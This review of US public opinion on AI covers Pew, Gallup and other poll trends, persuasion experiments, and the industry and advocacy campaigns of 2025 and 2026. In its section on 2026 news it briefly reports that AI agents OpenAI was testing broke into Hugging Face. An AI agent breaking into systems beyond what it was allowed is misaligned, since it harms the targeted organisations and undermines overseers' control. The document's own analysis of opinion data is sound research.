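- A large, one-sided campaign moves the average by a few points at most, and opinion returns to where it was after the campaign stops. If the average instead moved a long way and stayed there for months, with no event to explain it, opinion on AI would be for sale after all.

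## How stable opinion on AI has been

Americans became much more worried about AI between 2022 and 2023, and the national figures have barely moved since. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) gives each year's answers to the question about concern and excitement:

| Year | More concerned | Equally concerned and excited | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
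| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Concern rose by 14 points in one year, and the "equally concerned and excited" share fell by 10. Since 2023 none of the three figures has moved by more than 2 points, which could easily be sampling error. The 2021 figures are slightly less comparable with the rest because Pew asked that year about "artificial intelligence computer programs" and defined them first, as Roser (2026) points out in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*.

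OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the following spring well-known AI researchers warned that AI could cause human extinction. These events may explain the jump, but this explanation, like Page and Shapiro's, was made after the fact.

### Movement beneath the totals

The plateau since 2023 is weaker evidence of firm opinion than it looks, because individual changes can cancel out in the totals. Pew's totals for 2025 and 2026 are consistent with anywhere from 2% to 98% of Americans having changed their answers between the two years.

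Opinion did shift within some age groups. Concern rose from 42% in 2023 to 55% in 2026 among adults under 30, while it fell from 59% to 47% among people aged 50 to 64. The sample for each age group is small, and some people moved into an older group between surveys, but neither is likely to explain changes this large.

The parties also moved in opposite directions. According to Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025), concern among Republicans fell by 9 points between 2023 and 2025, to 50%, while concern among Democrats rose from 46% to 51%. By June 2026, Roser reports, the figures were 49% for Republicans and 56% for Democrats. Republicans went from about 13 points more worried than Democrats to 7 points less worried, while the national figure was 52% in both 2023 and June 2026. If the parties are about equal in size and few people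 changed party, at least one partisan in ten must have changed their answer.

Page and Shapiro's totals stay steady because random errors cancel out, but Pew's total stayed steady at least partly because real changes in different groups happened to offset each other. There is no reason to expect those changes to keep offsetting each other.

Answers to a Gallup question have shifted more than the plateau in Pew's data would suggest. Gallup (2026) found that the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026.

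### The same people, interviewed twice

Pew regularly surveys members of a standing panel, but the series above contains only yearly totals, so it doesn't show how many people changed their answers.

Research on abortion gives some idea of how stable opinion on AI might be. In *The Interactive Effects of Ambivalence and Certainty on Political Opinion Stability*, Luttrell, Petty and Briñol (2020) analyzed telephone interviews with registered voters in Florida, who said in early 1999 and again that June whether they were pro-choice or pro-life. Of the 418 people who answered both times, a quarter changed their answer. Only 41, about one in ten of the 418, switched between pro-choice and pro-life. The others who changed moved to or from "neutral" or "don't know". Most adults have relatively settled views on abortion, so a larger share might change their views on AI.

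The interviewers had also asked voters whether they had mixed feelings and beliefs about abortion, and whether they thought their views were absolutely correct. Voters with one-sided views were more likely to repeat their answer if they were sure of their views. For voters with mixed views, being sure made no clear difference.

Among voters who were completely sure of their views, each step up a five-point scale of mixed feelings raised the odds that they changed their answer by about half, but mixed feelings had no detectable effect among voters who were less sure. This may be why earlier studies disagree about whether ambivalent attitudes are unstable, since few of them took certainty into account.

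The three researchers had already found a stronger version of this in students' attitudes to organic food, alcohol and the presidential candidate Mitt Romney. Students who were sure of their mixed attitudes changed them more than students who were unsure. The Florida results show the same pattern, but too weakly to rule out chance.

Luttrell and colleagues think that certainty makes people trust whatever reaction comes to mind. A person whose reactions all point the same way gives the same answer every time, but someone with conflicting reactions may give one answer in January and the opposite in June, with equal confidence. This can happen even if the person doesn't feel torn. Voters who felt torn did switch more often than those who didn't, but the difference was about the same however sure they were.

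The study can't show whether the voters who switched had changed their minds or were only wavering. They were also older than most Americans, averaging about 60. But if the pattern holds for AI, someone who is sure that AI is both good and bad may have a less stable opinion than they appear to. A pollster who treats certainty as a sign of firm opinion would misjudge these people. They might still give Pew the same answer every year, because "equally concerned and excited" describes their view exactly. The instability should appear mainly when a question makes them choose a side.

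### How much depends on the question

Roser compared five American surveys with randomly recruited respondents and found more negative than positive answers in every one. The gap and the size of the middle group both varied a great deal. The table below shows four of these pollsters, including Quinnipiac (*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026) and Ipsos (ABC News, *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 2026). It also shows two polls by YouGov, whose respondents sign up for its panel themselves, one published in March (YouGov, 2026) and one from *Artificial Intelligence* (YouGov, 2025).

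| Poll | What it asked about | Negative | Middle | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, June 2026 | Concern or excitement | 52% | 37% | 9% |
| Gallup, May 2026 | More harm or more good | 39% | 52% | 9% |
| YouGov, March 2026 | Effects on society | 47% | 27% | 16% |
| YouGov, August 2025 | Benefits or drawbacks for society | 36% | 20% | 25% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Harm or good in daily life | 53% | none | 34% |
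| ABC News, October 2026 | Good or bad for society | 57% | none | 42% |

YouGov offered "don't know" as an answer in its 2025 poll, and 19% chose it, almost as many as said the benefits and drawbacks were about equal. So some of Pew's 37% may have no real view either.

The Gallup and ABC News questions are similar, except that only Gallup's had a middle option. If the same people had answered both, about a third of the public would have gone from the middle to "good" and about a fifth from the middle to "bad". Many people in the middle may therefore lean toward AI when they have to choose. The two polls were five months apart, though, and opinion may have changed in between.

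Negative answers outnumber positive ones in all six polls, but Roser's title goes too far, because one way of asking changes the result. In 2025, Ipsos asked Americans whether products and services that use AI have more benefits than drawbacks, and 42% agreed while 41% disagreed. Second Raven, in *What Do People Really Think About AI?*, put the same question to 500 American adults that October, and 50% agreed while 20% disagreed.

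Second Raven then had an AI interviewer ask people what they had been picturing. Most had thought of tools like ChatGPT, and others of search engines, fitness trackers or something futuristic. Their answers depended more on whether they had considered society as well as individuals. Of those who considered only the effects on individuals, 62% said the benefits were greater and 10% disagreed. Of the 36% who also considered society, 31% said the benefits were greater and 39% disagreed.

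Second Raven promotes this kind of interview, so it has an interest in showing that ordinary polls miss something. People also explained their answers after giving them, so some who answered negatively may have cited job losses to justify their answer. But polls with separate questions about AI's effects on society and on the respondent also show a gap. In the ABC News poll, 57% said AI was bad for society and 49% said it was bad for them personally.

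Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, found that Americans see AI as riskier for society than for themselves, but rate its benefits about the same for both. In October 2025, they asked 2,519 Americans to rate risks and benefits separately on five-point scales. About 49% put the risk to society in the top two points, but only 24% put the risk to themselves there. For benefits, the figures were 26% for society and 25% for themselves. Polls could therefore become more favorable if a company got people thinking about their own chatbot, or less favorable if a campaigner got them thinking about society, without anyone's beliefs about AI changing.

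Mixed views were common in the same survey. About 86% of respondents thought AI would be at least somewhat risky for society, and 75% thought it would be at least somewhat beneficial, so at least 60% must have thought both. That is far more than Pew's 37%. However, "somewhat" was the middle of the scale, so some of these people may have picked it twice because it was the safe answer.

### How far values explain opinion

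If people's values keep their opinions on AI stable, their values should predict those opinions. Flanders and Nungsari tried to predict whether people thought AI was good or bad for humanity from their answers to hundreds of other questions in the World Values Survey.

General optimism about science and technology was the best predictor of opinion on AI and among the leading predictors in all 24 countries. Trust in institutions, education and openness mattered more in some countries than in others. This is the survey's best evidence that opinion on AI is anchored in broader attitudes. The link is not very surprising, since someone who thinks technology improves the world will usually think the same of AI.

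Broader values predicted opinion on AI much less well. Flanders and Nungsari sorted people into 11 groups by their values and social position, leaving out anything they had said about AI. The share with a favorable view ranged only from 49.1% to 62.2% across the groups. Of everyone in the survey who gave an opinion, about 57% were favorable. Guessing "favorable" for all of them would therefore be right about 57% of the time, and knowing each person's group would hardly improve on that.

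The same value can also be linked to different views of AI in different groups. People who relied less on religious authority were more favorable to AI in one secular group, but possibly less favorable in a group that trusted institutions and took part in civic life. The countries with the most favorable views were religious and traditional, and weren't especially optimistic about science.

The groups are somewhat uncertain, because other reasonable ways of sorting people produced noticeably different groups. Since each person answered only once, the survey can't show whether science optimists keep their views on AI for longer. The survey is evidence against a simple version of the anchored view, in which a person's general outlook determines their opinion of AI. About 12% of respondents had never heard of AI, so they had no opinion of it.

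### After the break-in and the resignations

If public opinion on AI is easy to change, the months of alarming news in 2026 should have changed it. In July, according to the AI evaluator METR, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could cause human extinction. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter described a surge in public attention to AI risk. Digital Market Reports wrote that by early October the leader of OpenAI's safety reports had also quit.

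Quinnipiac asked the same question before and after most of these events. In March, 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, and 34% expected more good than harm. In the poll released on September 30, the figures were 53% and 34%. Even with a sampling error of about 4 points on the change, these results rule out a large rise in concern on this question.

But the question may not have captured the effect of this news, since someone could become frightened of AI agents that break into other companies' computers and still find AI useful at work. In the September poll, 73% were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, though a single reading can't show whether that worry had grown. Even then, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to do harm, and 33% about AI agents doing harm on their own.

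YouGov did report rising worry in the United States and Britain, in *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) and *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*. Both articles appeared in September, while the warnings were in the news. In Zaller's model, a temporary rise would be largest at that time, so this one may not have lasted.

Opinion had also begun to grow more negative before the break-in. The Quinnipiac University Poll reported in March that more Americans saw AI as harmful in their daily lives, and Gallup had recorded its 8-point rise by May. Attributing the difference between a 2025 poll and an autumn poll to the July break-in would therefore be a mistake, because most of the change came earlier.

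### Whether views are sorting by party

Republicans and Democrats disagreed about who should regulate AI before they disagreed much about AI itself. In March 2025, Pew Research Center found that 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, while 33% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats trusted the European Union to do so. But three months later, the two parties were almost equally worried about AI in daily life. Eom and colleagues also found little difference in October 2025, when 47% of Republicans and 49% of Democrats rated AI's risk to society in the top two points of the scale.

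Most polls since then show Democrats more worried than Republicans. The best evidence comes from repeated questions, such as those in Pew's series. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* also compares responses from 2023 and September 2026. The share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% to 61%, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. Views of AI companies have diverged too. The Washington Times (2026) reported in May on a poll in which OpenAI's favorability was 12 points higher among Republicans than among Democrats, up from 1 point in 2024.

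The gap between Democrats and Republicans may have widened this autumn. In May, YouGov (2026) found that 77% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a late September poll by the AP-NORC Center, a research group at the University of Chicago, in which the figures were 76% and 54%. President Trump had called warnings about AI a "hoax" earlier that month, and some Republicans may have followed his lead. But the two pollsters used different panels, so part of the drop among Republicans may reflect differences between the polls.

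If voters are following their party leaders, opinion on AI has been easy for those leaders to move. Zaller's model implies that it should also become harder for anyone else to move. The national average could stay near 52% while this happens.

Partisan sorting on AI is far from complete. In the ABC News poll, 47% of Republicans said AI was bad for society, compared with 63% of Democrats, so a large minority in each party still disagrees with its majority. Labow reports that similar shares of both parties want the government to give high priority to keeping AI under human control and protecting workers. Asked which party would handle AI better, 23% of adults chose the Democrats, 21% the Republicans, and 39% said they trusted neither.

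## How far a single message about AI moves opinion

Researchers need randomized experiments to show what changes opinion on AI, because polls can show only that it has changed. In the experiments so far, messages of a few hundred words have changed many people's answers. They changed beliefs about AI more than support for regulating it, and when one team checked two months later, it found no effect on policy views.

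### A politician's statement about jobs

In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) report the largest of these experiments. They surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. About three in ten formed a control group and read nothing. The others read one of three versions of a three-paragraph text by an invented politician. In the optimistic version, the politician expected higher productivity and new jobs, and promised to promote AI and automation. In the pessimistic version, the politician expected fewer and worse jobs, and promised to protect workers. In the balanced version, the politician called the future uncertain, described both possibilities and promised both kinds of policy.

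The researchers then asked whether politicians should intervene on automation and AI. In the control group, 64% said yes. The optimistic statement lowered that share by 2.6 percentage points, while the pessimistic one raised it by 6.7 and the balanced one by 4.0. If the two sides of the balanced statement had offset each other, as opposing frames often do, the rise would have been about 2 points. The actual rise isn't clearly different from that.

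People also wrote down their reasons. Readers of the pessimistic statement were 12.1 points more likely than the control group to mention job losses. That is about one extra person in eight, but the statement changed the yes-or-no answer of only about one in fifteen. This is consistent with Zaller's model, in which other considerations can outweigh a new one.

These effects were measured among people who read the statement more carefully than most people read a real politician's statement. Participants had to answer questions about it correctly before they could continue with the survey. The effects roughly doubled when the researchers excluded people who had made many mistakes on those questions, although the remaining readers may have differed in other ways.

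Support for political action also didn't correspond closely to support for particular policies. Respondents could choose any number of policies from a list of nine. All three statements, even the optimistic one, slightly raised support for redistribution, education and constraints on big technology companies. Part of the effect must therefore have come from reading about AI and jobs, whatever the politician promised.

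The results also varied by country. The pessimistic statement raised demand for intervention by 10.8 points in Italy and 6.3 in the United States. In Germany the estimate was 2.7 points, and none of the three statements clearly affected demand for intervention there. Battiston and colleagues report no significant differences between countries, but the gap between Italy and Germany is larger than chance would usually produce.

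### Willing to sign, but not signing

Battiston and colleagues also offered respondents three real petitions on Change.org, one for each version of the statement. Nearly 43% said they would sign one, but only about 3% did. Part of the gap may be because the link to the petition appeared only on the survey's last screen.

The researchers couldn't match signatures to the statements people had read, so the effect on actual signing is unknown. Willingness to sign the request to politicians fell by 3 points after the optimistic statement and by 3.5 after the balanced one. The pessimistic statement made no clear difference to willingness to sign, though it persuaded more people that politicians should act.

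The statements also brought people's opinions closer together. The optimistic statement reduced demand for intervention only among people who had been pessimistic, while the other two raised concern about job losses mostly among people who had been optimistic. Among those willing to sign a petition, the share choosing the balanced one rose by 3.9 percentage points after the optimistic statement and by 6.1 after the balanced statement. Webb's theory predicts the opposite, that conflicting information drives people with mixed views to extremes.

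The exceptions included people over 65, among whom the pessimistic statement raised willingness to sign the pessimistic petition by 7.7 points. Polarization also rose among people who were neither working nor studying, and among those who already disliked technology. The invented politician had no party, so readers couldn't reject the statement as coming from the other side.

### Beliefs move more than policy views

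Other experiments measured both beliefs and policy views. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) gave Americans a favorable paragraph about AI and the environment, an unfavorable one, or nothing. Those given the favorable paragraph read that AI could cut energy use in buildings by about 8% by 2050, and by 40% in combination with other policies. Those given the unfavorable one read that adding AI to every Google search would take as much electricity as Ireland uses. The final sample was 2,142 people.

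On a scale from −100 to 100, the control group rated AI's effect on the environment at 8.5, or slightly positive. The favorable paragraph raised the rating by 20.5 points and the unfavorable one lowered it by 29.4. Support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies, measured on a scale of the same length, moved about a fifth as much.

In May 2024, another team surveyed about 3,000 Americans, some of whom first read a mock news article of just over 400 words. The article described either how AI could improve health care, jobs, public safety and education or how it could harm them. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 7, AI's likely effects on these areas and on people's quality of life. The favorable article raised the average rating by 0.40 points, and the unfavorable one lowered it by 0.80.

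| Experiment | What people answered | After good news about AI | After bad news about AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battiston and colleagues | Gave job losses as a reason | −2.9 points | +12.1 points |
| Battiston and colleagues | Wanted politicians to intervene | −2.6 points | +6.7 points |
| Brodeur and colleagues | AI's effect on the environment (−100 to 100) | +20.5 | −29.4 |
| Brodeur and colleagues | Stricter regulation of AI companies (−100 to 100) | −4.2 (not significant) | +5.4 |
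| Mock news articles | AI's effects in five areas (1 to 7) | +0.40 | −0.80 |
| Mock news articles | Importance of federal regulation (1 to 7) | No clear change | +0.21 |

Beliefs moved more than policy views partly because a paragraph about electricity use bears directly on whether AI harms the environment, while views on regulating AI companies also depend on what people think of government, business and jobs, which the paragraph didn't address. Some readers may also have been repeating what they had just read. People who read any of the texts rated themselves as less informed about AI and the environment than the control group did, which suggests that many had given the subject little thought before.

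A message can change people's views on a policy substantially when it is about that policy. The favorable paragraph in Brodeur and colleagues' experiment raised support for subsidizing AI-controlled heating and cooling by 15.4 points, nearly as much as it changed beliefs about the environment. The paragraph was about saving energy in buildings, so the subsidy was close to what it recommended.

The length of the message probably matters too. In 2021, Bingaman and colleagues tested single-sentence messages with pictures. Support for developing AI was 58% among people who saw no message, 59% after a favorable one and 55% after an unfavorable one. The mock articles had clearer effects. The favorable article moved the average answer on whether AI's benefits outweigh its risks by 0.24 points on a seven-point scale, and the unfavorable one moved it by 0.67. If answers have a standard deviation of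 1.5, the effects are 0.16 and 0.45 standard deviations.

In every row of the table, bad news moved people more than good news. This doesn't prove that people are more open to bad news, because the texts differed in strength and breadth. Brodeur and colleagues' favorable paragraph was about buildings, while their unfavorable one was about AI in general. This may be why only the unfavorable paragraph changed other opinions, lowering expectations of AI's effect on humanity by 10.5 points. On the subsidy question, however, good news moved people more.

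Brodeur and colleagues attributed each paragraph to either a scientist or a news report, and the choice of source made almost no difference. But neither source has an AI company's financial interest in what people think about AI. None of these experiments presented an AI company as the sponsor of a message, so they can't show whether people discount what the industry tells them.

### Warnings of catastrophe

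Some critics argue that warnings about human extinction distract the public from harms that AI already causes, such as bias and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi tested this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three experiments in 2024 with a total of 10,800 Americans and Britons. One group saw five news headlines, with their opening lines, about AI's catastrophic risks, another saw five about its present harms, and a third saw five about its benefits. A control group saw no headlines.

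The headlines about catastrophe made people think AI was more capable of causing one. The increase was 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, on which the increase of 0.31 points was no longer significant after correcting for the number of tests.

Concern about present harms didn't fall consistently. In the second experiment, people who had seen the catastrophic headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which just missed statistical significance after the correction. In the third, they rated it 0.11 points higher, statistically indistinguishable from no change. Participants thought present harms were more likely than catastrophic ones, whatever they had read.

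This is good evidence against the idea that worrying about extinction makes people worry less about other things. It is weaker evidence against distraction in politics, because a legislature has time for only a few bills, while a survey respondent can give every risk a high rating.

Some campaigners object for a different reason. They think extinction is a poor theme for winning supporters. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. The team came from advocacy and campaign organizations. Each respondent saw fifteen sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children, and those about existential risk did worst.

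However, Trippenbach and colleagues measured which messages people preferred, not whether the messages changed opinions. People may be poor judges of what would persuade them. The headlines in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments changed beliefs about catastrophic risk, so even the least popular of the six themes can have an effect.

Longer reading about severe risks changed some opinions but had no clear effect on others. In Hou, Hao and colleagues' *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), 97 Americans read excerpts from three articles about large-scale dangers from AI, a set the researchers called "Doomsday". Afterward they had a more negative view of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. Their views didn't clearly change on whether AI would replace human workers, or on how responsible users and developers are for harm. The results were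 inconclusive even on whether humans might lose control of AI.

The researchers assessed these changes with Bayes factors, which compare how likely the data are if opinions shifted with how likely they are if opinions stayed the same. For AI's effect on society, the data were about 147,000 times as likely if opinions had shifted. This measures the strength of the evidence, not the size of the shift. For safety testing the figure was 37, but the questions asked before and after the reading were different, which could explain some of the apparent change. The researchers also compared these readers only with their own earlier answers, not with people who had read something else.

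### Messages that changed little

Hou and colleagues designed their experiment mainly to test the effect of wording. Critics of the AI industry often object to describing AI systems as if they were people, because it may lead the public to overestimate them. The other 718 participants read seven or eight pages explaining either chatbot technology or the systems that recommend videos and products. Some read that nobody fully understands how AI models "think and make the decisions they do". Others read the same material without the human comparison, with that phrase replaced by "the mechanisms behind them".

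The wording made little or no difference. When the researchers combined the results for the two technologies, the evidence favored no meaningful effect on 12 of 13 outcomes and was inconclusive on the other. People read the material only once, in a session averaging 38 minutes, so the experiment can't rule out an effect from years of hearing AI described in human terms. But it suggests that a message's content matters more than whether it uses such terms.

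*AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, part of a 2019 report on American attitudes to AI, describes an older experiment with mostly weak results. Respondents read that the United States and China were beginning an AI arms race. Some also read one of three short articles. In one, a national security official urged heavy investment to stay ahead of China. In the other two, Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking each warned that the race could lead to a catastrophic war, and Hawking also appealed to the good of all people.

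The articles had little effect on support for investing in military AI or cooperating with China, except that the Musk article reduced agreement with military investment by 27%. Hawking's similar warning had no such effect, and because three articles were tested on two questions, the one exception could be partly due to chance.

Respondents' answers to the two questions were almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.05, although the questions mentioned that each policy hindered the other. Many people may not have thought of the two policies as alternatives. Those who had read the Musk article were more likely to treat them as alternatives.

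Another experiment appears to show that news about AI reduces trust. In Nikolova and Angrisani's *The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust* (2025), 1,491 Americans read three short reports, on language, medicine and dating. Half read about advances in AI and half about other scientific advances. Trust was lower for the AI advances by 0.75 SD in language, 0.23 SD in medicine and 1.22 SD in dating.

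These large differences are between ratings of different innovations. In the dating reports, for example, one group read about relationships with chatbots and the other about the brain chemistry of love. Someone can trust research on brain chemistry more than a chatbot companion without having changed their mind about either. Everyone read some news and nobody rated AI beforehand, so the experiment can't show whether news about AI raises or lowers trust in it.

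Nikolova and Angrisani's results show how much people's reactions depend on which use of AI they have in mind. People trusted an AI system that detects cervical cancer nearly as much as an experimental treatment for ovarian cancer.

### Working for an algorithm

People may learn more about AI from their own experience than from reading about it. In February 2023, researchers tested both with American workers on an online labor platform. They first asked the workers whether governments should use algorithms instead of people to decide such things as where to send police patrols, who gets parole and who gets food stamps.

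Three days later, the workers received a job. Some were told that an algorithm had chosen their task, others that a member of staff had. Some got the $3 task they were meant to want, and the rest were told they were less suitable and got the $1 task. In fact, everyone did the same work, sorting eight expert comments by tone. The comments were about either AI or fashion. Workers who read about AI saw seven favorable comments and one unfavorable one, or the reverse. Four to seven days later, about 1,500 workers completed a final survey, which appeared to come from a different employer and asked again for their views on algorithms in government.

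Having an algorithm as a boss had no detectable effect on those views, even among workers it had turned down. The workers had noticed the algorithm, though. Those with an algorithmic boss were less satisfied with their assignment and put less effort into the task, and some complained that an algorithm couldn't know how well they would perform.

This is only weak evidence against the view that experience of AI anchors people's opinions. An eight-minute job is a poor substitute for losing a career to AI or using a chatbot every day for a year. The workers may also have seen no connection between a task on a website and a parole hearing.

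The expert comments changed views. For example, workers who read the favorable comments were 12 points more likely than those who read about fashion to support using AI to decide where to step up enforcement against illegal construction. Those who read the unfavorable comments were 8 points less likely to support it. But the comments had little effect on views about parole and restraining orders, where support for AI was already lowest.

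In this experiment, favorable comments had the stronger effect overall. Most of the workers had opposed these uses of AI, so the unfavorable comments may have added little to what they already believed. But that can't fully explain which messages work, because many people in Battiston and colleagues' survey already expected AI to destroy jobs, and the pessimistic statement still moved opinion more than the optimistic one.

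In both experiments, people moved toward arguments they had started out against. Workers who had been skeptical of AI became more favorable after reading good news about it, and the pessimists in Battiston and colleagues' experiment responded to the optimistic statement. This fits the idea that opinions on AI are weakly held. But both experiments took place before Republicans and Democrats began to diverge on AI, and neither used party labels, so the same arguments might meet more resistance now.

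### How long the effects last

Most of these experiments measured opinions only within minutes of the message, but the effect of the expert comments was still there four to seven days later. This rules out the simplest explanation, that workers were only repeating what they had just read.

Battiston and colleagues surveyed 2,991 of their respondents again about two months after the first survey. They no longer found differences between the groups in demand for intervention or in support for any particular policy. Between the surveys, Donald Trump had won the US election and the German government had fallen, and both events could have masked the effect of three paragraphs about AI.

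The follow-up was also too small to show that the effect had disappeared. If the groups kept their original proportions, the margin of error on the difference between the pessimistic group and the control group was about 5 points. The follow-up would probably have detected an effect that was still at its original 6.7 points, but not one that had shrunk to 3 points.

Battiston and colleagues suggest that the effect of their statements faded because the statements mainly reminded people of a subject, and that new information has a longer-lasting effect. The workers' experiment is consistent with this, since the workers read specific expert arguments and had to judge each one. But nobody has measured the effect of the same message about AI after a week and again after two months, so the difference in results could also come from the delay alone.

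Effects are also likely to be smaller outside a survey. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez and Nikolovski, 2026) reports an experiment on opinions about economic policy. One openly persuasive chatbot conversation moved opinion by 0.36 SD, but eight weeks of hidden persuasion during everyday chatbot use moved it by only 0.034 SD.

### Whether mixed feelings make people easier to move

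None of these experiments measured people's ambivalence about AI beforehand and tested whether it predicted who would change their mind. This is the main gap in the evidence. The claim that mixed feelings make the public easy to persuade about AI still rests on research on other subjects, such as low-fat diets and immigration.

Before showing anyone a statement, Battiston and colleagues asked people to describe in their own words how AI and automation were affecting jobs. An AI model classed 37% of the answers as pessimistic, 23% as balanced, 11% as optimistic and 29% as "don't know".

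The balanced group had more of an opinion than the "don't know" group. About three-quarters of the balanced answers showed moderate confidence and a fifth showed high confidence, while every "don't know" counted as low. But a balanced answer may only describe the labor market, so it isn't necessarily ambivalent. The fall in willingness to sign a petition came from people who had no clear view beforehand, which points to a lack of opinion rather than mixed feelings.

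In the workers' experiment, the results stayed much the same when the researchers left out people near the middle of the scale, who might have been indifferent. The people whose opinions moved were therefore not only those in the middle. But the middle of a single scale includes both ambivalent and indifferent people, so this result can't show how either group responded.

Hoes and Gilardi asked participants to rate AI's risks and benefits separately, but only after showing them the headlines. The headlines may have already influenced these ratings, so the ratings can't be used to predict the headlines' effect.

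A survey as large as Battiston and colleagues' could have tested whether ambivalent people respond differently to the statements. It would have needed two more questions before the statements, one about AI's good side and one about its bad side. If half the respondents were ambivalent, the survey would probably have detected a difference as large as that between a 10-point shift among them and a 3-point shift among everyone else. Detecting a smaller difference would take a larger survey.

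## What the industry and advocacy campaigns of 2025 and 2026 achieved

The AI industry spent money on both sides of the argument over regulation in the 2026 midterm elections. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) puts the total at $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. These campaigns reached people in ordinary life rather than in a survey, but they are weak evidence on whether advertising can change opinion on AI, because many of the advertisements didn't mention AI and voters weren't randomly assigned to see them.

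### Who paid

Leading the Future, the largest network, launched in August 2025. It wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that would override state laws. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) reports that the network has received $125 million from OpenAI president Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and its founders. One of the network's super PACs, Think Big, advertises to Democrats, and another, American Mission, to Republicans. An affiliated nonprofit, Build American AI, runs issue ads and doesn't have to name its donors.

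Public First, the main rival network, supports stricter regulation and has a similar structure, with one super PAC for each party and a nonprofit called Public First Action. The AI company Anthropic has given the nonprofit $40 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending the money on elections, although such a gift can free up other donors' money for elections. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and five other employees gave the network's super PACs about $3.2 million of their own money, according to Citation Needed's *Public First*, which tracks the network's finances.

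People and companies in the AI industry therefore funded both sides. OpenAI and Anthropic have each said they are independent of the political groups. But Molly White, who researches the industry's political spending, says in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) that the conflict mirrors the two companies' commercial rivalry. Critics also suspect that Anthropic wants rules that would help its business.

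Meta funds its own groups. It put $45 million into one that fights state AI bills, according to Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026). Smaller groups campaigned for regulation, including Guardrails Alliance, which describes itself as a group of workers and activists.

### What the industry told the public

Build American AI was the industry campaign's most direct attempt to change opinion. A person familiar with the group's plans said in Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* that it would spend at least $10 million on advertising by the following spring. Its leaders promised to highlight what AI could do for workers and communities.

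The group also paid social media influencers. IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat*, which relies on reporting by WIRED, describes two phases. Influencers first posted ordinary lifestyle content, such as family routines, and spoke well of American AI. Marketing agencies then offered some of them thousands of dollars per video to warn that Chinese AI threatened American jobs, privacy and security. Suggested scripts had them mention this while cooking or looking after children. Some posts carried an advertising label but didn't make clear who was paying. Several influencers turned the work down because they disliked the focus on China.

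AI companies were using the China argument long before these campaigns. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts that OpenAI's Sam Altman told US intelligence officials as early as 2017 that the company needed billions in government funding to keep up with China. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg told the US Senate that restricting American innovation would let Chinese competitors get ahead. In 2024, a website that Andreessen Horowitz paid for warned that a California safety bill would "let China take the lead on AI". A year later, a group with money from Meta ran advertisements with a similar message on Facebook and television. Transformer's main funder also finances work on catastrophic risk, so the publication isn't neutral, but its examples are on the public record.

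Amodei uses the argument to call for tighter controls on chip exports, while opponents of regulation use it to call for fewer rules at home. Much of its success has been with officials rather than voters. In the 2019 experiment on an AI arms race, an article in which a national security official urged Americans to stay ahead of China had little effect on readers' policy views.

Meta's own advertisements from July 2026 contained little that could change anyone's beliefs about AI. In *Meta's pro-AI ad campaign is conspicuously light on AI*, Bell (2026) complained that the company wanted people to reject "doomers" but didn't explain why.

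In August, Build American AI turned to data centers, the buildings full of computers that run AI systems. It had about $50 million in cash and began in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin, according to Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states*. It argued that the United States should build what it needs to lead in AI while protecting families, communities and the environment. The group also praised the governor of Texas for requiring companies to pay their own infrastructure costs. It was conceding part of its opponents' case in the hope that people would accept data centers on those terms.

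### How advocates of regulation tested their message

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups that the firm held in July and August 2026. In a dial test, people listen to a script and turn a dial to show how they feel about each part of it. Engagious tested conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women, and recommends a message in four steps:

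1. Start with present problems, such as job losses, data centers, harm to children and loss of privacy.
2. Describe the break-in at Hugging Face as an emerging problem.
3. Move on to future dangers, including people using AI to cause a catastrophe and AI threatening humans on its own.
4. Propose specific rules, such as government testing, incident reports and a "kill switch" for emergencies.

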